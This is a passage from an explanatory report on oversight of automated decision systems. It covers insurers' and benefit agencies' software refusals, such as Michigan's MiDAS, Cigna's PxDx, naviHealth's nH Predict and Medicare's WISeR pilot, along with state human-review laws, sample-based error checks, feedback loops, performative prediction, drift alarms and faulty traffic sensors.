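Parametric insurance removes the incentive to exaggerate damage but creates an incentive to tamper with the measurement. No national weather agency runs household sensors, so the insurer or the householder may control them. In the flood example, an insurer that owns the sensor saves £10,000 if the sensor reads two centimetres too low. A householder who controls it could collect £10,000 by standing it in a bucket of water.

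An independent company should install and calibrate the flood sensor, and the insurer and the policyholder should both have access to its readings. The contract should state the sensor's margin of error and specify what happens if the flood destroys it, because a missing reading must not count as zero. A second sensor nearby would help expose faults and tampering. If one sensor reads above a payment threshold and the other below it, a person should examine the evidence before the insurer decides not to pay.

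Households can't spread their risk across reserves, credit and a regional pool as Jamaica does, so parametric cover works best for them as a quick first payment alongside an ordinary policy. The household whose sensor read 18 cm would then have to wait for an assessor, but could still claim for the £15,000 of damage. With a reading of 21 cm, it would get £10,000 within days to pay for a hotel and a builder, and the insurer could deduct that from the final settlement.

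## Insurance refusals and the duty of human review

In much of the United States, a health insurer's software may approve a treatment by itself but may not refuse one. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed laws in 2026 on insurers' use of AI in coverage decisions, in addition to at least six that already had them. Most of these laws require a qualified person to make or approve any refusal on medical grounds, which protects patients only if that person sometimes changes the outcome.

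Insurance claims systems use records, such as diagnosis codes, doctors' notes and wage reports, instead of physical sensors. They still have much in common with traffic and heating systems. A missing document can cause errors in the software, as a broken detector can in a traffic signal, and a threshold still determines which cases get a closer look. Past decisions can also feed back into later predictions. If an insurer predicts how long patients need care from earlier stays that it cut short, its predictions will be too short. But the person a record describes can often explain it, if somebody asks and the question reaches them.

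### Why software may pay but not refuse

As with small property claims, a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal saves it money and leaves the patient to pay or go without treatment. Medicare is the public insurance that mainly covers Americans over 65. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, its private alternative, have a strong incentive to refuse because the government pays them a fixed amount per patient, however much treatment the patient receives.

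Federal rules from 2023 bar Medicare Advantage insurers from judging medical necessity with software that ignores a patient's individual circumstances. The rules also require a health professional to review each refusal based on medical necessity, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) from the health policy research organisation KFF.

Some suppliers design their software so that it cannot refuse requests. HIT Consultant (2025) describes a system from Humata Health that can only approve a request or send it to a clinician. Insurers should also check a sample of automatic approvals, because unnecessary treatment wastes money and can injure patients.

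It is less clear whether an insurer has refused a claim when it approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions, or "downcodes" the claim by paying for a cheaper service than the doctor billed. Most state laws on AI in health insurance cover only judgments of medical necessity, according to KFF. They may not apply when software decides that a policy excludes the treatment.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

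In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which made findings against people without human review. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records and treated some discrepancies as possible fraud.

In the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that MiDAS spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and truthfully reported no earnings after that. On their account, the software would calculate $500 for every week, including the weeks of unemployment, and treat the claimant as having concealed income. An appeals court repeated this account in 2019, at a stage when it had to assume that the allegations were true.

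MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer checked. It asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could receive an automatic finding of fraud, although nobody had examined whether they meant to deceive. The state demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, so a $1,000 overpayment could become a $5,000 debt before interest. The state could collect the money from wages and tax refunds.

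The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had some part in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong.

The lower error rate suggests that staff helped, but the two groups of cases may have differed. For example, staff may have handled more cases in which the person had answered the questionnaire. Even with staff involved, nearly half the findings were wrong, so some human involvement was far from enough to protect people.

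The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### Cigna's batches and naviHealth's targets

Unlike Michigan's agency, the health insurer Cigna had doctors sign its refusals. Its PxDx system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the procedure appropriate. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used the system to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. They would have needed about 20,000 hours at four minutes per file, the pace of the court attorneys in Los Angeles.

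Cigna has described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment for routine tests. The company says it reviews these claims after patients have received the care, but patients may still have to pay if a claim is refused. A class action alleges that the doctors refused claims in batches without proper review. The case was still open in autumn 2026, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of health insurers.

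The US Department of Labor similarly accused a large claims administrator of refusing claims in bulk without assessing each one. KFF reports that the company settled and set up a fund to compensate patients, so that case also ended without a court finding.

The lawsuits over nH Predict concern how much freedom reviewers have. This software, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The lead case against UnitedHealth, filed in November 2023, is about Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken a leg and an ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. The family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died.

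HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The target may have applied to an average over many patients, which would allow individual exceptions. Even so, an employee who often extended stays on medical grounds would have struggled to meet it.

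In February 2025 a judge allowed a lawsuit to proceed on claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients. In March 2026 another judge ordered the company to hand over information about how it built the nH Predict software and whether it meant the software to replace doctors. That summer the plaintiffs were seeking to represent a wider class of patients. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar class action. The claim that the software, rather than clinicians, had decided when care ended was still unproven as of autumn 2026.

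### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) combines private software with compulsory review by clinicians. Traditional Medicare seldom requires doctors to get approval before treating a patient. Since 1 January 2026, however, it has required this approval, called prior authorization, in six states for certain procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain. Six technology companies handle the requests for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare.

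The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). Two safeguards are meant to counter this incentive: a clinician must review every refusal, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. But the second safeguard has little effect if few people appeal. In 2022, people appealed 6.4% of traditional Medicare's prior authorization refusals and won 28.7% of those appeals. At those rates, a company would lose its payment for fewer than 2% of refusals.

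CMS can also pay companies less if they score poorly on quality. But its actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*.

The best evidence that human review changes decisions in the pilot comes from Texas. A Washington Post analysis, summarised by the sleep medicine association AASM, found that 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review. If both figures cover the same requests, reviewers approved 22 of every 38 that had initially failed. That would be a large correction, though some doctors may have supplied better documents in the meantime.

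It is unclear who makes the final decision. CMS says that licensed clinicians decide on every refusal. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* quotes an unnamed engineer who claims that CMS employees make the final determinations and that the companies' technology matters little. To know who was responsible for a refusal, a patient needs the reviewer's name and employer on the decision letter.

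Some patients did not get a letter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records and published them. In February 2026 CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although initial decisions were due within three days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. CMS also questioned the pattern of refusals by Washington state's company, whose letters were sometimes blank or incomplete. The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed most or all of the problems.

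In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026), writing for EFF, concludes that the pilot has led to widespread delays and refusals, with reports of harm to patients. Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures once completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

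The pilot has reduced treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) covers a study that compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% and the other procedures by 19.5%. The researchers could not tell whether patients had needed the treatments they did not receive, so these reductions alone cannot show whether the reviews are accurate.

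In May 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, ruled in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* that CMS should have submitted the notice creating the pilot to Congress. In July the Senate voted against considering a repeal. The pilot was still running in early December under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December, and CMS plans to expand the pilot.

### Who chooses the files

UnitedHealth's chief financial officer said in July that AI does not decide whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna also say they never use AI to deny claims or care. Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, accepts that this is technically true, but argues in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* that software determines which requests "enter the denial risk pathway". The software approves straightforward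 requests and sends the rest to clinicians, so only requests that go to clinicians can be refused.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, all of them valid, and its clinicians wrongly refuse 10% of the requests they read. If they read every request, they refuse 100 patients. If software first approves 800 requests, the clinicians read the other 200 and refuse 20. The software prevents 80 wrong refusals, but it also determines which patients still risk one, and these may just be the patients whose doctors write notes that the software handles badly.

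The insurers' reply would therefore be convincing if their clinicians judged files accurately, because a patient whose file went to a clinician would then lose only time. The experiments on reviewers give reason to doubt that accuracy. The unmarked files that insurers can mix into reviewers' queues to counter suspicion are ones the software would have approved, so they would also test how much the software's sorting affects decisions. If clinicians refuse many of them, a patient's result depends heavily on the sorting. Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, refusal and reversal rates separately for requests that the software did and did not send for review. Those figures would be useful, but the two groups contain different cases, so only the test with unmarked files would isolate the effect of the sorting.

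### What appeals reveal about errors

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals, or about 9% of all refusals. The 80.7% reversal rate cannot be applied to the other 3.6 million or so refusals, which were not appealed.

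People who appeal are more likely to have a strong case, a doctor willing to help or a treatment they can't do without, so they are not a random sample of those refused. KFF adds that a reversal may mean the original request lacked a document. In that case, the first decision may have followed the rules even though the patient needed the care.

A random sample of refusals gives a better estimate of the error rate than the share of appeals that succeed. The inspector general of the US health department examined 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) estimates that 13% of the refusals concerned requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. That year insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that people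 appealed, so using the reversal rate as the error rate would have overstated it about sixfold.

An error rate of 13% still affects many people. Insurers refused 1.5 million requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of those decisions after an appeal. If 13% were wrong that year too, there were about 195,000 wrong refusals, and more than 100,000 of them stood. Human review did not always prevent such errors. HHS OIG also sampled refusals to pay for treatment that patients had already received and found that 18% were wrong, mostly because staff had overlooked something or because of faults in the insurer's system.

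In 2026, the inspector general published figures on care after a hospital stay that show how misleading reversal rates can be. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Share of all refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
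| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Patients who appeal refusals of nursing care win more than twice as often as those who appeal the other two kinds of refusal. But the share of all refusals that are reversed is similar for all three kinds. Neither measure gives the true error rate, because nobody has checked the refusals that patients accepted.

A reversal rate of 95% is still a warning sign, and HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concludes that some patients were initially refused necessary care. NaviHealth handled half of the nursing requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves. When naviHealth's refusals were appealed, insurers reversed 97% of them. These results do not show how nH Predict affected the refusals, because the inspector general did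 not compare decisions made with and without it.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may also reverse refusals to protect their plans' official quality ratings. If an insurer upholds a refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's rating. The insurers' trade association, AHIP, objects that the inspector general ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of this care, according to Connole. That variation may justify careful checks before admission, but it does not explain why insurers reversed nearly every refusal that someone appealed.

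The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals against nH Predict refusals and that only about 0.2% appealed. Like many news reports, it wrongly treats the reversal rate as an error rate. If both figures are right, successful appeals show an error in about two refusals per thousand. The true number could be far higher, but estimating it requires checking a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

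### What the rules require of a reviewer

The weakest state laws prohibit only using AI as the sole basis for a refusal, so a doctor who signs everything may satisfy them, as Green found with similar government policies. Arizona's stricter law requires medical directors to "exercise independent medical judgment" and prohibits them from relying solely on recommendations from any other source (Mondaq, 2026). *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes similar wording in Utah, as well as several other approaches. The last column of the table suggests evidence that an inspector could request, though the laws do not generally require it.

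| Rule | Reviewer's duty | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgment | How long each file was open, and notes specific to the patient |
| Utah, from January 2027 | Reach a judgment separate from the AI's recommendation | A provisional decision recorded before the recommendation appeared |
| Georgia, from January 2027 | Review and approve every refusal | How often reviewers rejected a proposed refusal |
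| Washington, since June 2026 | A qualified health professional makes the refusal; AI can't be the sole basis | The professional's licence, and reasons that cite the patient's record |
| Indiana, since July 2026 | Read the medical record before the insurer downcodes a claim on AI advice | A log showing that the reviewer opened the record |
| Florida bill, not passed | Review every claim denial and verify AI-generated information | The documents used to verify it |
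| Commissioners' model bulletin | No review of each refusal required | The insurer's tests, audits and written controls |

None of this evidence is conclusive by itself. A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it, and a low rate of disagreement may mean that the software is good. But a doctor who signed 300 refusals in an hour, with the same sentence as the reason for each, can't have reviewed them individually. An inspector should also ask about targets like naviHealth's.

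Some states let regulators notice problems without waiting for complaints. Washington requires insurers to report how many requests they refused with the help of AI. Maryland requires quarterly reports on refusals, including whether software played a part, and its insurance commissioner can investigate a sharp increase. Texas lets its commissioner inspect the software at any time. But a count of AI-aided refusals means little without the number of requests, because an insurer that runs every request through AI will report all its refusals as AI-aided, even if its clinicians are careful.

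Florida's bill was broader because it applied to all claim denials. It passed the state House but failed in the Senate, according to IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*. Industry representatives argued that insurers are legally responsible for their decisions whether or not they use AI. That is true, but the appeal figures suggest that few people hold insurers to that responsibility.

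The National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted its model bulletin on AI in 2023, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026. It covers every kind of state-regulated insurance, including home and car claims, which the medical laws don't cover. Insurers must make sure decisions involving AI comply with existing insurance law, and regulators can ask for records of testing and audits. An insurer could satisfy the bulletin while using well-tested software to refuse claims without human review, provided no other law forbids it.

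State laws also leave out many patients, because federal law generally exempts health plans that private employers fund themselves from state insurance rules. Most workers with insurance from an employer belong to such a plan. Federal law entitles them to a "full and fair" review of their claims, but KFF notes that the government has not yet explained what that means when an insurer uses AI. Medicare Advantage plans have their own federal rules. On 2 December 2026 the House passed a bill that would increase oversight of prior authorization in these plans, according to News India Times' *House Passes Rep. Ami Bera-Led Bipartisan Legislation To Improve Healthcare Access* (2026). The Senate has not yet voted on it.

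## Finding errors in decisions nobody reviews

Inspectors found the 13% error rate in Medicare Advantage refusals by examining a random sample, whether or not the patients had appealed. An organisation that runs an automated decision loop can check its own decisions the same way every week. These checks come too late to prevent the errors they find, but the organisation can correct those errors and estimate how many similar ones there are.

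### What to log and measure

Nobody can check a decision afterwards without knowing what the software knew when it acted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses the term "decision–action lineage" for a record that links the source data to the decision, the action and its effect. For a loop without review, each entry should contain:

- the time, the software version and the thresholds in force
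- the measurements or documents that the software used, with a mark on any value that was missing or estimated
- the software's choice, and any change a guard made to it
- the action that the equipment or payment system confirmed
- the outcome, which someone adds later, such as the final repair bill

It is easy to forget to mark estimated values in the log. The program in Nashville fills gaps in its sensor data, so without a mark, a reviewer could mistake an estimate for a radar reading. Logging every decision, not only the unusual ones, needs little storage. At 500 bytes each, Nashville's 193,000 decisions a day would take up less than 100 megabytes. Claims logs contain personal data, so an insurer also has to limit who can read them and for how long.

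Ordinary IT monitoring shows whether the software is running and how fast it responds. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learned system can pass those checks while its decisions get worse. The operator should also track the inputs, the mix of decisions and the effects on people. For a heating system, that could mean tracking the share of sensors reporting, the number of settings the guard changed and the temperature of the coldest flat.

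There is little evidence that monitoring tools work. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources. Of the 78 that presented an approach or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated monitoring in live use. A buyer should ask the supplier which real faults its tool has caught and how many false alarms it raised in the same period.

### How many decisions to check

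Suppose a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors. If 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows 100 wrong decisions in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, after *n* checks without an error, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ *n*.

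Measuring an error rate takes more work than showing that it is low. The number of checks needed is about

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

where *p* is the expected error rate and *m* is the acceptable margin either way. For a rate of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, *n* is about 3,000.

| Aim | Decisions to check | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below 1%, if no errors turn up | 300 | 50 hours |
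| Show that the rate is below 0.1%, if no errors turn up | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| Measure a rate near 2% to within one point | 750 | 125 hours |
| Measure a rate near 2% to within half a point | 3,000 | 500 hours |

The total number of decisions hardly affects how precisely a sample can estimate the error rate, once that total is much larger than the sample. Traditional Medicare processes over a billion claims a year, according to CMS. To estimate how much of its spending breaks the payment rules, CMS has reviewed about 37,500 claims a year, or fewer than one in 25,000. CMS says the sample of about 6,000 in an earlier programme was enough for a national figure but too small for separate rates by contractor or type of service.

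The arithmetic assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 70%, a clean sample of 300 shows that the error rate is below about 1.4%. The organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by adding some cases with known errors to the ones they review.

Investigators can also collect the facts again instead of rereading the file. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* describes how American states do this for unemployment benefits. Every week, each state draws random samples of paid and denied claims, and investigators question claimants, employers and others. They record about 110 items per case, some both before and after the investigation, so analysts can see which fact the agency got wrong.

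Even this check is weaker for denials. Investigators completed 19% of the sampled paid cases without interviewing the claimant, but between 41% and 56% of the denied cases, depending on the type of denial. A claimant may be the only person who can explain why a document was missing. The samples are also small, at 150 cases a year for each of three types of denial. If about 11% of a state's denials of one type are wrong, 150 cases measure that rate only to within five percentage points either way, so an apparent rise to 14% the next year could easily be chance.

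### Errors that fall on a small group

In an invented example, software makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them about people who applied on paper. It gets 20% of those 200 wrong (40 decisions) and 0.5% of the other 9,800 (49 decisions). The overall error rate is 0.89%, which looks good. A random sample of 300 decisions would contain about six paper applications, and there is roughly a one in four chance that the software would have decided all six correctly.

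The organisation should instead draw a separate sample from each group. If it checks 100 paper applications and 400 others, it can expect to find about 20 errors in the first sample and two in the second. It must weight the results by group size, because dividing 22 errors by 500 checks would give an overall rate of 4.4%, about five times too high.

Averages in real data can hide differences this large. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief from the National Employment Law Project, analyses the American unemployment samples for 2023. States wrongly denied 11.26% of the claims they rejected because of low past earnings, but the rate was 56% in cases where the agency had recalculated the worker's earnings without applying the rule that lets earnings from a different period count. These cases made up 7% of the denials and about 36% of the wrongful ones, so an agency that corrected this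 step could prevent a large share of the errors. In Georgia the rate for this group was 84%, but the sample included only 11 such cases.

Medicare's figures vary in a similar way. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* puts improper payments at 6.55% of spending in the 2025 financial year, but at 24.12% for medical equipment and supplies. Improper payments can include underpayments and payments with too little paperwork to judge, so they are not necessarily fraud (CMS, 2026).

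Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) publishes figures by group for a system that pays people without review. New claimants of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, can request an advance on their first payment. A machine-learning model scores each request for fraud risk. Staff decide the high-risk requests, and most others go through automatically the same day. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, compares how often the model referred requests from each group to staff and how often staff then refused the advance. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral.

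| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 times | 0.86 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times (not statistically significant) |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 far more often than people aged 35 to 44, and a smaller share of those referrals were correct. Requests from the older group were therefore more than 2.8 times as likely to be referred by mistake, assuming that staff refused the right requests. DWP decided to keep using the model while it retrains it. It argues that staff make every refusal, and that a referral typically delays payment of an approved request by only one day. That delay is a minor harm for most people, although people request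 advances because they can't pay their bills.

DWP treats a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable and also tests whether chance could explain it. The test for chance matters in small groups, where a few cases can change the ratio a lot. An organisation that compares 20 groups at 95% confidence should still expect about one false alarm each time. Each false alarm leads to an inquiry, and perhaps to unnecessary retraining that introduces new errors.

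DWP could examine only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered DWP's questions about the others. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes Amnesty International's objection that such systems may be "untestable for discrimination". The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined confidential information and was satisfied that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. But other inputs can vary with nationality, so the IMA's finding doesn't explain why the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often. DWP could fill some of the gaps in its data by surveying a random sample of claimants separately from their claims.

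In traffic control and heating, the groups to compare are often places. A city can report waiting times for each crossing, and a landlord can compare top-floor flats with the rest of the building.

### Data that confirm the loop's own mistake

Checking more of a loop's past decisions doesn't help if those decisions determined which outcomes anyone can see, as when a lender refuses a loan or an insurer doesn't investigate a claim.

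Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a month from each of two garages, A and B, and 5% of the claims from each are fraudulent. It can investigate 100 claims a month. In the first month, it happens to find three frauds at A and two at B, so the software assigns 60 of the next 100 investigations to A and 40 to B. Investigators find fraud in 5% of the claims they check, three at A and two at B. The software counts every uninvestigated claim as honest and calculates a fraud rate of 0.3% for A and 0.2% for B. It therefore assigns 60 investigations to A and 40 to B again.

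On average, this repeats every month. A accounts for 60% of detected fraud, as forecast, and A's honest customers face 50% more investigations than B's. More data won't correct the mistake, because the difference in detected fraud comes from how the software assigns investigations.

Dividing frauds by investigations instead of claims would show the same 5% fraud rate at both garages. This works only if the insurer chooses claims at random within each garage. If the software picks the most suspicious claims, the insurer needs a separate random sample that ignores the score. DWP does this for its advances by sending staff some randomly chosen low-risk requests, mixed with high-risk ones. It doesn't tell staff the risk score or that the model made the referral. High-risk requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in the random sample, so the model finds fraud, but the assessment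 gives no figure for how much fraud the model misses.

The warning sign is a difference between groups that appears in the loop's records but not in the random sample. If the true fraud rate is 5%, an insurer would need about 1,500 random checks at each garage to reliably detect that one had 1.5 times as much fraud as the other. Few insurers would pay for that. A cheaper rule is to treat the garages alike until random checks show a difference larger than chance would explain. If garage A does have more fraud, the insurer will miss some of it in the meantime, but its own earlier choices won't lead it to single out honest customers.

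Refused claims are easier to check than refused loans, because an investigator can find out whether a pipe burst even if the insurer hasn't paid for the damage.

### Predictions that change what people do

A prediction can also change the behaviour it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives examples with opposite effects. A video service that expects a viewer to like a video displays it prominently, which makes the viewer more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers take that road and fill it.

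Suppose a service predicts that a side road will take *x* minutes, and drivers' reactions make the actual time 30 − 0.5*x*. A prediction of 10 minutes attracts so many drivers that the road takes 25. If the service uses each result as its next prediction, the road then takes 17.5 minutes, then 21.25. The predictions settle at 20, where the prediction and the result agree.

If drivers react more strongly, the actual time might be 50 − 1.5*x*, where *x* is the predicted time. A prediction of 20 would still come true, but a first prediction of 18 would lead to actual times of 23, then 15.5, then 26.75 if the service used each result as its next prediction. Each correction overshoots by more than the last, and updating more often only makes the swings faster.

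Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general version of this result, which Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020. Repeated retraining settles on one model if

*ε* < *γ* ÷ *β*

Here *ε* measures how far the data shift when the model changes. Training tries to reduce the loss, a score for errors. *β* measures how strongly a change in the data affects the slope of the loss, and *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. The model that training settles on best fits the data that its own use produces, but another model might still do better once in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because the available data give no reason to change the model.

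Operators will rarely know these quantities, but they can plot the forecast error after each update. In the unstable example, the errors are +5, −7.5 and +11.25 minutes. Three consecutive errors that alternate in sign and grow in size are a reasonable trigger for an alarm. Random errors would produce that pattern about one time in 24, so an operator who updates monthly would investigate a false alarm roughly every two years.

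Calibration, a common accuracy check, can miss the problem. A forecast is well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the cases with a predicted risk of 10% turn out badly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events (2025)* shows that a forecast that influences outcomes can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the differences between cases. To measure this influence, an operator can compare places or days where the loop acts on its predictions with others where it only records them.

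Two loops can disturb each other. A navigation app may send drivers down a side street, where the signal responds with a longer green. The main road then gets less green and slows down, so the app sends even more drivers to the side street until it fills up too. Each system's log shows a sensible response to the traffic it measured. Heat pumps that all restart together after a shortage are a simpler case of loops acting at once.

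Regular swings in both loops' actions may mean that the loops are reacting to each other. An operator might set an alarm to go off after three successive swings larger than any in the same season a year earlier. To check the cause, the operator can hold one loop at a fixed setting for a day and see whether the swings in the other stop. A false alarm means a day of less responsive control. If the loops belong to different organisations, the test needs cooperation, so a city should agree on a contact at the navigation company before it has a problem.

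### Drift

Drift is a change in the world or the sensors that makes a once accurate system less accurate. A new housing estate changes the traffic at a junction, and a rise in the price of headlamps makes an insurer's repair estimates too low. A loop can also cause its own drift through performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction (2026)* explains as a shift in the data that follows from using the model. Operators should find out whether the drift came from outside or from the loop itself before retraining.

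One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts cases into bands and compares each band's share now with its share in a reference period:

PSI = sum, over all bands, of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose an insurer sorts claims into two bands, above and below €1,000. If the share above €1,000 rises from 20% to 35%, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.12. If it rises from 20% to 45%, the PSI is 0.30. A common alarm threshold is 0.2, so only the larger rise would trigger an alarm.

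Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested how often such alarms go off for no reason by simulating 30 days of monitoring with census data in which nothing had changed. With 50 cases a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 it raised one on about 12 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 on none. Singh used ten bands, so a daily batch of 50 puts only about five cases in each band, and a difference of one or two looks like a large change. An insurer with 50 claims a day should calculate the PSI weekly, even though it may then notice a change several days later.

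Another method in the experiment, MMD, raised almost no false alarms but also detected almost none of the changes that Singh introduced. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best, detecting the largest change on up to 90% of days with less than one false alarm a month. Operators may get more false alarms than that. If each of 14 independent inputs has a 5% chance of a false alarm every day, there will be at least one on about half of all days.

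A better way to choose a threshold is to divide the number of false alarms staff can investigate by the number of checks run in the same period. If staff can investigate one false alarm a month and 14 checks run each day, each check can have a false-alarm rate of about 0.24%. With a threshold this strict, smaller or slower changes go unnoticed for longer.

A drift alarm shows that cases have changed, which may be harmless. After a hailstorm, for example, an insurer receives many more claims for dented roofs, but its software may still price them correctly. The useful response to an alarm is to check an extra random sample of recent decisions. If the sample is 300 files and each takes ten minutes, every false alarm leads to 50 hours of work.

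### Faulty and manipulated sensors

Road sensors fail often. *Sim2Signal (2026)* cites an older seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors, in which 25% reported no data and the others missed an average of 29% of their measurements. Detectors commonly fail by always reporting zero, which looks like an empty road.

A city can use normal traffic to decide how long a detector may register no vehicles before triggering an alarm. If ten vehicles a minute usually pass at random intervals, the chance of a minute with none is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. A city that checks 500 detectors every minute would then get about 33 false alarms a day. If it waits 90 seconds, in which 15 vehicles would normally pass, it gets one false alarm every four or five days. The longer wait delays a real alarm by only 30 seconds and avoids dozens of pointless inspections. At night, when one vehicle passes every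 two minutes, the same standard means waiting half an hour. Traffic lights release vehicles in bunches, so a city should adjust these times using its own records.

Detectors that miss only some vehicles are harder to spot. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control (2026)* simulated missed detections under max-pressure control. Performance fell sharply as the affected detectors missed more vehicles, while the number of affected lanes mattered much less. Comparing a detector's hourly counts with its neighbours' can reveal the fault. For a detector that normally counts 600 vehicles an hour, a shortfall of more than about 75 is unlikely to be chance, though a closed road or a holiday could explain it.

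Software can reconstruct missing readings. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, report that their method cut average travel time by 12.75% in simulations with failed sensors. They also tested it on an hour of real roadside data with half the detector channels switched off, and ran a prototype with a commercial signal controller for nine hours. But the method assumes another program has already flagged the bad data, so it can't replace monitoring. It could also make a broken detector easier to ignore, which is another reason to mark estimated values in the log.

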